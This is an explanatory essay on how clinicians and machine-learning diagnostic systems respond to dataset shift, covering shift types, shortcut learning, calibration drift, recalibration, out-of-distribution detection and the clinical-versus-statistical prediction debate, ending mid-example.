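# How human experts and automated diagnostic systems respond to changed conditions

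## What it means for a doctor or a diagnostic system to be sensitive to change

A diagnostic algorithm is software that turns patient data into a diagnosis, a risk score or an alert. Some algorithms analyze images, such as X-rays or photographs of skin. Others combine laboratory results, vital signs and medical history to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease. Most recent ones use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from many past cases rather than following rules written by an expert. Those patterns hold only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and in medicine new cases become less similar over time as hospitals buy new scanners, treatments improve, patients move and new diseases appear. Doctors face the same changes, and many people expect them to cope better than algorithms do.

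Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that clinicians often find their experience inadequate for a new situation and then work cautiously, outside their "comfort zone". A machine-learning system, they wrote, can miss a relevant change and keep making errors with full confidence. A 2022 primer on cancer screening, *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection*, makes a stronger claim about practitioners, stating that they "can subconsciously adapt", while algorithms need monitoring and regular updates. If this is true, clinicians are a natural safeguard against an algorithm's errors. Challen (2019) noted in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* that people generally assume they are, but doubted that clinicians who work alongside such systems will develop the skill to take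 over when one makes a mistake.

Challen and colleagues support the human half of the claim with only one citation, a machine-learning paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) that has no data on clinicians. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains only a few lines about people, and these tend to count against the claim, since they describe recognising one's own ignorance as a "key (and often rare) skill". The paper is more concrete about machines, giving the example of a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and does very badly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence. Several of the paper's authors had seen this themselves.

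### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Sensitive to change" has two nearly opposite everyday senses. It can mean harmed by change, as a plant is by frost, or able to detect it, as an instrument is. For a doctor or a diagnostic system, it helps to ask separately whether accuracy holds when conditions change, whether the doctor or system detects the change, and whether they then act well, for example by ordering another test, asking a colleague or withholding a verdict. Amodei and colleagues include all three in their goal for learned systems. A system should perform well on the new data and detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can take a conservative course or ask for human input.

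A doctor or diagnostic system can stay accurate after a change without noticing it, or notice it without responding well. Suppose a small hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and the new images are slightly brighter. An algorithm that screens them for pneumonia happens to rely on features that brightness does not affect, so it stays as accurate as before without detecting the change. The radiologist sees at once that the images look different, but mistakes some of the brightness for infected lung and diagnoses too much pneumonia for a month. If the radiologist then realizes that the readings have become unreliable and sends every patient for a CT scan, that is still a poor response. A hospital can also respond well without understanding the problem. If it already requires a second reader for every positive result, it may catch the errors before anyone has worked out their cause.

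The claim compares clinicians' caution, which is a matter of noticing and acting, with algorithms' errors as well as their unawareness. The comparison is uneven because a clinician could be thoroughly cautious and still lose more accuracy than an algorithm.

Caution can lower a doctor's accuracy score. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison of an algorithm with dermatologists in which both had difficulty telling benign from malignant moles, but the dermatologists leaned towards diagnosing cancer. Leaning that way may still be better, because a missed melanoma usually harms the patient far more than an unnecessary biopsy. The nearest equivalent for an algorithm is a fail-safe that withholds a prediction when confidence is low or the case is too unlike anything in the training data.

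### Dataset shift and its kinds

Researchers call a mismatch between the data an algorithm was trained on and the data it is used on *dataset shift*. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines it as any difference between training and use in P(x, y), the probability of each combination of findings x and disease y. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, applies the term only when the mismatch also causes the system to underperform. The wider definition is more useful for comparing clinicians with algorithms because it leaves open whether accuracy falls, and sometimes it doesn't. Challen and colleagues, for example, mention a sepsis detector that was trained on intensive-care patients and later did well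 in a community hospital.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the link between input and disease stays the same. For example, some clinics mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before photographing it. The ink has no bearing on whether the mole is cancerous. The supplement to the letter describes a test of a commercial melanoma classifier on the same lesions with and without ink. The classifier's rate of correctly clearing benign lesions differed by up to 40%, depending on the marking.

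In *prevalence shift*, the disease becomes more or less common while its appearance stays the same. The letter's example is a chest X-ray model that did poorly in hospitals with different underlying rates of pneumonia. The types of pneumonia also differed, so the example does not show prevalence shift alone.

*Concept shift* means that the same finding comes to mean something different. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. With older laboratory tests, a positive result pointed almost exclusively to a heart attack, but newer, high-sensitivity tests turn positive in a variety of conditions. An algorithm that learned from the old results would overestimate how strongly a new positive result indicates a heart attack. A doctor might make the same mistake, and the source that Finlayson and colleagues cite for this example describes the trouble clinicians had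 adapting to the new test. The Covid-19 pandemic similarly changed how fever relates to bacterial sepsis, which led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a sepsis alert.

The letter by Finlayson and colleagues sorts its examples by what changed in the world rather than by these statistical kinds. It puts the ink under behaviour, the pneumonia rates under population and setting, and the troponin test under technology. Knowing where a change came from is not enough to tell how it affected the data.

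Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings, so by their definition a new scanner that alters how a given disease looks would count as concept shift. Work on medical imaging does not follow this definition. For example, *Automatic dataset shift identification* (2024) sorts changes in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs into prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two. The looser usage has an advantage, because it separates a change in how images look from a change in what a familiar sign means, as a clinician would also want to do.

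Prevalence shift and concept shift are also easy to confuse, since both change how likely the disease is given a finding. A cough is more likely to mean influenza in January than in July, which is a prevalence shift. Influenza causes coughs at the same rate in both months, so correcting the base rate corrects the estimate. The change to the troponin test caused a concept shift because the finding then had new causes, and adjusting for how common heart attacks are would not have corrected the estimate.

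In practice, different kinds of change tend to occur together. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) followed an algorithm from development into a Vietnamese hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test set. The training images came from two types of X-ray equipment, and the hospital used only one of them. Many of the abnormal images that the algorithm missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in 0.46% of the training examples. The algorithm's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal images it caught with the share of flagged images that were abnormal, fell from 0.831 to 0.653.

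### How to measure accuracy

Studies in this literature use several standard measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who do not. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if an algorithm is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will have the disease.

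Whether a study finds a problem can depend on which measure it reports. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 48.4% of patients are abnormal, as in the Vietnamese training set, 89% of its alarms are correct. If only prevalence changes, that share falls to 78% at the hospital's prevalence of 27.9%, and to about 16% in a screening programme where 2% of people have the disease. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC would stay the same, so a study that reported only those would show no change, even though a doctor answering the alarms would notice that a larger share were false. Calibration can also worsen over time. Finlayson and colleagues cite a cardiovascular risk model whose predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones, most plausibly because more patients were taking statins.

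### What a fair comparison needs

To test the claim, a study should first have the doctors and the diagnostic system judge the same cases, because otherwise one may get easier patients. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), a systematic review of medical imaging, found 82 studies that compared the two. Only 25 tested the algorithm on data from outside its development sample, and only 14 of those had the algorithm and the professionals read the same images. In those 14, they performed about equally, with a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% for the algorithms and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificities of 92.5% and 90.5%. Using the same cases also allows a more powerful paired test, which counts the patients that one side got right and the other got wrong, though researchers do not always use it. *Image-based artificial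 intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026) pooled eight same-patient comparisons, in which sensitivity was 88% for AI and 77% for clinicians, but those studies lacked formal paired tests.

Even a perfect test on unfamiliar cases shows only who is better on those cases. To learn who lost more, one needs a score for each side before the change and another after it:

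algorithm's extra loss = (algorithm before − algorithm after) − (clinicians before − clinicians after)

Suppose an algorithm reads 95% of familiar scans correctly and 86% of scans from a new machine, while radiologists go from 84% to 83%. A study of the new scans alone would show that the algorithm is three percentage points better, but not that it lost nine points while the radiologists lost one. The first result is enough for a hospital choosing a reader for next week, but the second is needed to judge who can serve as a safeguard when conditions change again. The radiologists' score on familiar scans also acts as a control, because if their accuracy and the algorithm's drop by the same amount, the new scans may just be harder to read.

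Researchers test algorithms this way fairly often. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a skin-lesion contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% to 58.8% when the images came from a more varied set.

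Many published comparisons do not report how clinicians performed under the original conditions. *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks* (2022) is typical. The model's AUC fell by 0.074, from 0.931 on internal images to 0.857 on external ones. It still outperformed two radiologists, who scored 0.799 and 0.749 on the external images, but the study does not report their results on the internal images, so readers cannot tell whether their performance dropped too. The better radiologist would have lost almost nothing if their internal score had been 0.80, but as much as the model if it had been 0.873.

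Evidence on how clinicians respond to changed conditions is sometimes missing. Mohammadi, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, pooled clinicians' accuracy on internal test sets only, although several of the studies with external sets had included expert readers. They pooled algorithms' results in both settings, and specificity was higher on external data (88%) than on internal data (78%). But only two of the 28 studies tested the same algorithm in both settings, so the two averages mostly describe different algorithms and are not evidence that algorithms improve when conditions change.

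The full design is feasible. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* (2026) measured both the model and two radiologists in an internal and an external group, but the groups had 37 and 30 patients, too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference in loss.

The last requirement, and the hardest to agree on, is that clinicians and the algorithm have equal information. At the Vietnamese hospital, the radiologists had clinical details about their patients while the algorithm had only the image, so part of its apparent decline may be due to missing information. Most experiments solve this by showing clinicians the image alone. That isolates skill at reading images, but it also removes the patient's history, the examination and any broken-leg cue, meaning a rare, decisive fact that a person can see and a statistical formula does not contain. If clinicians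 do adapt to change, they may do so largely by using such facts. An image-only experiment can therefore show whether clinicians' or the algorithm's image reading holds up better when conditions change, but testing the safeguard claim as Challen and colleagues put it would require giving clinicians all the information they normally have.

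## What happens inside an algorithm when conditions change

A machine-learning algorithm starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the formula on past cases with known diagnoses, measures how far each output is from the recorded diagnosis, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a chest X-ray classifier with about seven million parameters this way in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The procedure does not favour medically sensible patterns, so any feature that reduces the error can come to influence the output, whether it is a white patch in the lung or a marker in the corner of the film.

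Developers then usually freeze the parameters, so the algorithm performs the same calculation on every later case. Many image classifiers compute a raw score for each diagnosis on a fixed list and turn the scores into probabilities:

probability of diagnosis k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all diagnoses on the list

Many diagnostic classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the diagnoses they were trained on. Suppose a classifier covers three skin conditions and gives a photograph raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The top condition gets a probability of 94%. If a photograph of a condition absent from training produces the same scores, the classifier will give it the same diagnosis at 94%, and that diagnosis will be wrong. The classifier has no option for "none of these", and the 94% only compares the listed diagnoses with one another. An unfamiliar image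 may get a low top probability, but the conversion doesn't guarantee it.

*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* compares a network's performance on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument held to the skin, and on ordinary close-up photographs of the same 350 lesions. The network had been trained on dermoscopic images. Its accuracy fell from 79.7% on those images to 68.9% on the close-ups, and the number of melanomas it missed rose from 8 to 38 out of 106. It classified 76 lesions correctly only in the dermoscopic image and 38 only in the close-up. Accuracy fell far more for some lesion types that were scarce in training than for the rest.

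### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Surgical ink was probably a shortcut for the melanoma classifier that raised false alarms on pen-marked moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports the full test, on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The classifier raised false alarms on 17 of the benign moles when they were unmarked and on 58 when they were marked with ink. Cropping the marked images to little more than the mole reduced the false alarms to 3. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common on the melanomas in the training images.

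The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the melanoma scores enough to push many benign moles over the fixed cut-off for an alarm, but the ranking of the moles changed little.

Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia classifier could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. They trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers ranked the Mount Sinai and NIH images only by each hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861. Much of the classifier's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

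A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two training hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

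To find out whether the pneumonia classifier exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When Mount Sinai and NIH both had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut made the classifier look better in the usual test, on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but made it worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap is large.

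*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms. When they also matched the patients on scanner and on the urgency of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance.

### When the disease becomes rarer

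Even if an algorithm uses no shortcuts, a larger share of its alarms are false when the disease is rarer, as in the earlier screening example. Counting patients shows why, here for 1,000 people and an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
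| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 67% | 14% |

If the algorithm outputs a probability, the old prevalence is built into that number. Bayes' rule shows where. It uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

odds of disease given the findings = likelihood ratio × prevalence odds

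The likelihood ratio says how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. In a pure prevalence shift it stays the same, so the correction only has to replace the old prevalence odds with the new ones:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A prevalence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 2% to odds of about 0.0204, so the multiplier is 0.0204 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.082. A patient with a score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.082. The corrected probability is 0.082 ÷ 1.082, or about 0.08, so an uncorrected algorithm would overstate this patient's risk more than sixfold.

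The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no retraining. It does not change how patients rank by predicted risk, so the AUC stays the same. In logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating risk, it means changing the constant term, or intercept. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes such an update to a model for Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the coronary arteries. The complication that the model predicts occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, and the researchers adjusted only the intercept. If the cities differed only in incidence, moving from the lower rate to the higher one would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 33%.

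In a concept shift, the likelihood ratio changes. Suppose 60% of patients with bacterial sepsis have a fever and 10% of other patients do, so a fever multiplies the odds of sepsis by 6. Then a new virus arrives, and 40% of the other patients have a fever too. A fever now multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If one patient in ten has sepsis both before and after, the prevalence correction has no effect. The algorithm still gives a feverish patient a 40% risk, but the true risk has dropped to 14%. It gives a patient without a fever a 4.7% risk, but the true risk has risen to 6.9%, because the absence of fever is now weaker evidence against sepsis. A prevalence correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it cannot lower one estimate and raise the other. *Learning from drops*, which deals with cancer tests on blood and other fluids, recommends adjusting the intercept when only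 the baseline risk differs, and re-estimating the effects of individual predictors when their links to the outcome have changed.

### Slow drift

Both kinds of change can accumulate over years. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay, built on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested on the following nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before (Van Calster and colleagues put the AUC at roughly 0.75), but all increasingly overpredicted risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the odds correction, that fall alone would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%.

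The overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. Other studies rank the methods differently, so the choice of method does not reliably protect against drift. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated over time and tree-based models gave predictions that were somewhat too extreme.

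A model's predictions can move in the opposite direction from actual outcomes. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that in Great Britain and Ireland its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores, but surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The model's AUC showed no systematic decline.

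### Retraining and why it lags

Developers can handle some changes just by preparing the input better. Challen and colleagues mention a retinal-scan system that worked on one scanner but not on another until its developers standardised the images from each. For most other changes, developers need to refit the algorithm to recent cases. They can adjust the intercept, rescale all the predictions, re-estimate the effect of each finding or rebuild the model from scratch. Re-estimating more of the model corrects for more kinds of change, but it requires a larger number of recent cases with known outcomes. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that with few recent outcomes, adjusting the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model, as long as the error was mostly a general over- or underestimate.

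Updating a model requires known outcomes, which take time to collect. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, so no operation could contribute to an update until a month later. About 1% of the patients died. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that just checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At that death rate, 100 deaths would require about 10,000 operations, or two years of surgery at a hospital that performs 5,000 a year.

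When a new disease appears, there are no labelled cases of it. Challen and colleagues describe a similar problem when regulators withdraw a drug. Someone can edit a rule-based system by hand, but a machine-learning system has no past data on the alternative treatment. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals plan for announced changes, such as new guidelines or software, and also track performance automatically. They note that with either approach, hospitals cannot correct for some shifts until they have enough data from the new setting.

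Updating can also fall short when data are plentiful. The surgical study covered 1.7 million operations, and its models were trained on 2013 cases and followed through 2023. An automated procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This stabilized the calibration of all three models but restored accuracy only in the readmission model, and that model's sensitivity fell below its starting level. The procedure could adjust the models' existing predictions but could not re-estimate the effects of individual findings.

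A successful algorithm can also make the data used to retrain it misleading. Suppose a model flags patients who are likely to die, and doctors treat them early and save some of them. The new records show dangerous findings followed by survival, so a model retrained on them will rate those findings as less dangerous. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a simulation of this effect based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining, the mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.

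### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An algorithm can at least avoid classifying a new kind of case before labelled examples exist. *Out-of-distribution detection* scores how unusual each input is compared with the training data, and the system rejects inputs above a cut-off or passes them to a clinician. The simplest methods flag an image when the network's most likely diagnosis has a low probability, so they miss unfamiliar images that the network classifies with high confidence. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images, or how well the image fits a generative model trained on ordinary images.

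How hard it is to detect an unfamiliar image depends on what is unfamiliar about it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) separates "far" cases, such as images from a different type of scan, from "near" ones, such as a disease that was absent from training but appears in otherwise similar images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that separating photographs of the retina from other pictures may be fairly easy, because clinics take retinal photographs under standard conditions. This check would catch a file sent to the wrong algorithm. The standard conditions don't help detect a new disease, which is a near case, because the image still comes from the usual camera and shows the usual anatomy.

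An image's unusual appearance is also a poor guide to whether the diagnosis will be wrong. In the pneumonia study, a network trained on examples from all three hospitals correctly identified 96% of the Indiana images as Indiana's. Yet classifiers trained on only Mount Sinai or only NIH images showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy on the Indiana images, although there were so few pneumonia cases that the study could have missed a loss. A detector that rejected every image from an unfamiliar hospital might have discarded many correct readings.

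Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found that a change in the mix of diseases can make a diagnostic model less accurate. They tested a skin-disease model on cases from clinics whose images it had not been trained on. The correct diagnosis was among its top three for 74% of the cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients, so who took the photograph made little difference. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, these figures rose to 84% and 79%, while dermatologists' accuracy changed by only two points in either group. A detector that looks for unusual photographs could easily miss a change in the mix of diseases.

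Detectors that examine one case at a time cannot identify a pure prevalence shift, because each case looks like those in the training data. They can also miss a concept shift, since a troponin result can look ordinary after its meaning has changed. Finding such changes requires statistics over many cases, which drift monitors compute.

Detectors, too, can give mostly false warnings when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 200 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it will flag 45 unfamiliar ones and about 500 familiar ones, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right.

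### How much foundation models help

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. Broader training should leave fewer inputs unfamiliar and reduce the influence of any one hospital's quirks. The dermatology model partly tests this. Its developers first trained its image component on a web-scale collection of pictures with text descriptions, then trained the model on 41,290 skin cases. Its similar accuracy on clinicians' and patients' photographs is consistent with a benefit from broad training, but the study did not include a version without that training, so the benefit may have come from the variety of the skin cases. The model was still vulnerable to a changed mix of diseases.

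Rikhye and colleagues collected more examples, particularly of rarer conditions, and retrained only the model's final layer, which turns the internal representation of a case into a diagnosis. Accuracy rose to 86% on clinicians' photographs and 84% on patients' photographs, about the same as when they retrained the entire network. Retraining one layer is much less work, but someone still has to find and label the cases.

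Complex models that predict risk from patient records have no obvious advantage over simpler ones. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, concluded that using few variables and recalibrating locally matter more than a sophisticated architecture when a model moves to a new hospital. One of its examples, a random forest with 20 variables, performed moderately well when transferred to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there.

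Training data from the past, however broad, cannot include a disease that did not yet exist or establish how common a known one will be in a particular clinic next winter. With a language model, a user can describe the new disease or the local prevalence in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

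## How clinicians notice and adjust to change, and where they fail to

A doctor can act on a new fact without retraining. If the laboratory announces that it has switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a doctor who understands the announcement can interpret results differently the same day, before anyone has collected labelled cases. A model with frozen parameters still processes the results as if they came from the old test.

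Doctors can also use facts that nobody has recorded. The Glasgow-Blatchford score is a points formula for judging the danger of bleeding in the stomach or bowel. It has no entry for blood thinners, although these drugs make severe bleeding more likely. As Alur, Laine and colleagues note in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), the patient's electronic record may not mention them either, for instance because the patient has rarely seen a doctor, but an emergency physician can ask about them.

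Knowledge of causes helps clinicians too. A dermatologist knows that surgical ink lies on top of the skin and that a colleague put it there, so she wouldn't treat ink as a sign of cancer however many ink-marked melanomas she saw. The melanoma classifier that raised false alarms on marked moles could use only the correlation between ink and melanoma. A doctor who is unsure can also delay the diagnosis. Repeating a blood test or examining the patient again in two hours can make a hard case easy, whereas a classifier works from whatever inputs it receives.

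Finlayson and colleagues rely on these abilities. In their supplement, they list ways to detect each type of dataset shift, and for most types they ask frontline clinicians to report signs of it, such as new note templates that the IT department may have missed, or model risk estimates that look less sensible for outpatients than for inpatients. The supplement gives no figures on how often clinicians succeed in doing this.

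### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In the example, as Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick with 0.84.

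Researchers leave such facts out of their formulas because each one is rare. Grove and Meehl accepted that these facts still matter, since many different rare facts can together affect a sizeable group of patients. Such facts matter even more after dataset shift, when something that almost never occurred in the training data may occur every day. A person who understands it can act on it at once.

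Meehl nevertheless thought that people treat cases as broken legs far too often. The hip cast is a good reason to override the equation because it is nearly certain that the leg is broken and that people in hip casts do not go to the cinema. Most reasons for overriding a formula are much less certain on both counts. A psychiatrist who dismisses a high predicted risk of relapse because the patient seems newly determined may be wrong about the determination or about whether it prevents relapse.

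Simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 1,000 patients and disagree about 200 of them. They are right equally often on the other 800, so the 200 decide which is more accurate overall. The clinician would be more accurate if he or she were right about more than 100 of those. Studies have generally found that clinicians are not more accurate than formulas, so Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong.

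The main evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed rule for combining the data, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. It substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while they substantially outperformed it in only 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that talking with the patient gives them an advantage. But the meta-analysis doesn't measure how much accuracy either side loses when conditions change, and many of the predictions it covers are about behaviour and have little to do with diagnosis.

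Grove and Meehl noticed a gap in their own arithmetic. Clinicians also disagree with a formula when they see no broken leg, often because they weigh the same facts badly, or differently from one day to the next. Of the 200 disagreements above, perhaps 40 are deliberate overrides, and the clinician is right in 30. The other 160 come from inconsistent weighing, and the clinician is right in 60. The clinician is therefore right in 90 of the 200, so the formula does better overall. Yet banning deliberate overrides would replace 30 right answers with wrong ones and correct only 10 errors. If real clinicians resemble this one, the best policy is to follow the formula unless there is a clear-cut reason to override it. Grove and Meehl recommended such a high threshold in that case, but they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

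They also discussed a form of dataset shift, in reply to clinicians who objected that a published formula might not suit their own patients. They argued that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies and loses 10% when it moves to a new clinic, it is still more accurate than clinicians, unless the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones. They added that clinicians face the same difficulty, because each relies on a "subjective equation" formed by particular training in a particular place, and it may transfer to a new clinic no better than a written one.

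The first half of that reply depends on the loss being modest. Grove and Meehl were considering formulas that add up a few predictors, which often work well even with randomly changed weights. An image classifier that relies on shortcuts can lose almost all its predictive power, as the hip-fracture model did on matched patients. The second half of the reply is stronger, because a radiologist who trained on one hospital's patients has also learned from a limited sample.

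### Testing whether doctors know something the formula does not

Comparing clinicians' accuracy with a score's cannot show whether clinicians have useful information that the score lacks. An emergency physician might know exactly which patients take blood thinners but be so inconsistent about everything else that the score is more accurate overall. Alur and colleagues therefore designed a test to detect the extra information directly.

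The study used records of 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Each record included the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse, and whether the physician admitted the patient. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

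Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians look poor. The table compares their decisions with simple rules that admit everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off.

| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's judgement | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
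| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Guidelines allow patients with a score of 0 or 1 to go home. By these rounded figures, that rule would have spared roughly 220 people a hospital stay but sent home perhaps 15 more who needed one. Whether it is better than the physicians' judgment depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission. The physicians did slightly better than the most cautious rule, which admits everyone with a score above 0.

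To test whether physicians used information beyond the nine entries, the researchers took pairs of patients with identical entries, swapped the two admission decisions in each pair, and counted the errors again. If the decisions had depended only on the entries and some random variation, swapping would have reduced errors about as often as it increased them. Among 1,000 pairs, the swap changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those it increased errors, because the physician had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the one who did not. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

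So the physicians admitted far too many people overall, but they could tell apart patients whom the score could not. An algorithm limited to those nine entries could never learn the difference, however complex it was, though one with access to medication lists and doctors' notes might learn some of it.

The researchers acknowledge in general terms that a decision can influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to take to an urgent procedure than one who has gone home, which would bias the result in the physicians' favour. The bias is probably limited, because different specialists usually decided on the procedure, and discharged patients counted if they were readmitted. The test also covered only ordinary working conditions. It confirms that physicians have information they could use to respond to a change, but does not show whether they would use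 it well.

### Telling a real change from a run of odd cases

Clinicians usually need to see more than one patient to notice a change, because surprising results also occur when nothing has changed. How much a surprising result should count depends on how likely a change was beforehand and how much more likely the result is if the change has happened.

Imagine that a laboratory has begun using a new batch of chemicals, and a doctor puts the chance that it has distorted the potassium results at 5%. The next patient's potassium is oddly high, which is three times as likely if the results are distorted. Bayes' rule gives

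odds before the result = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
odds after the result = 0.053 × 3 = 0.158
probability of distortion = 0.158 ÷ 1.158 = 14%

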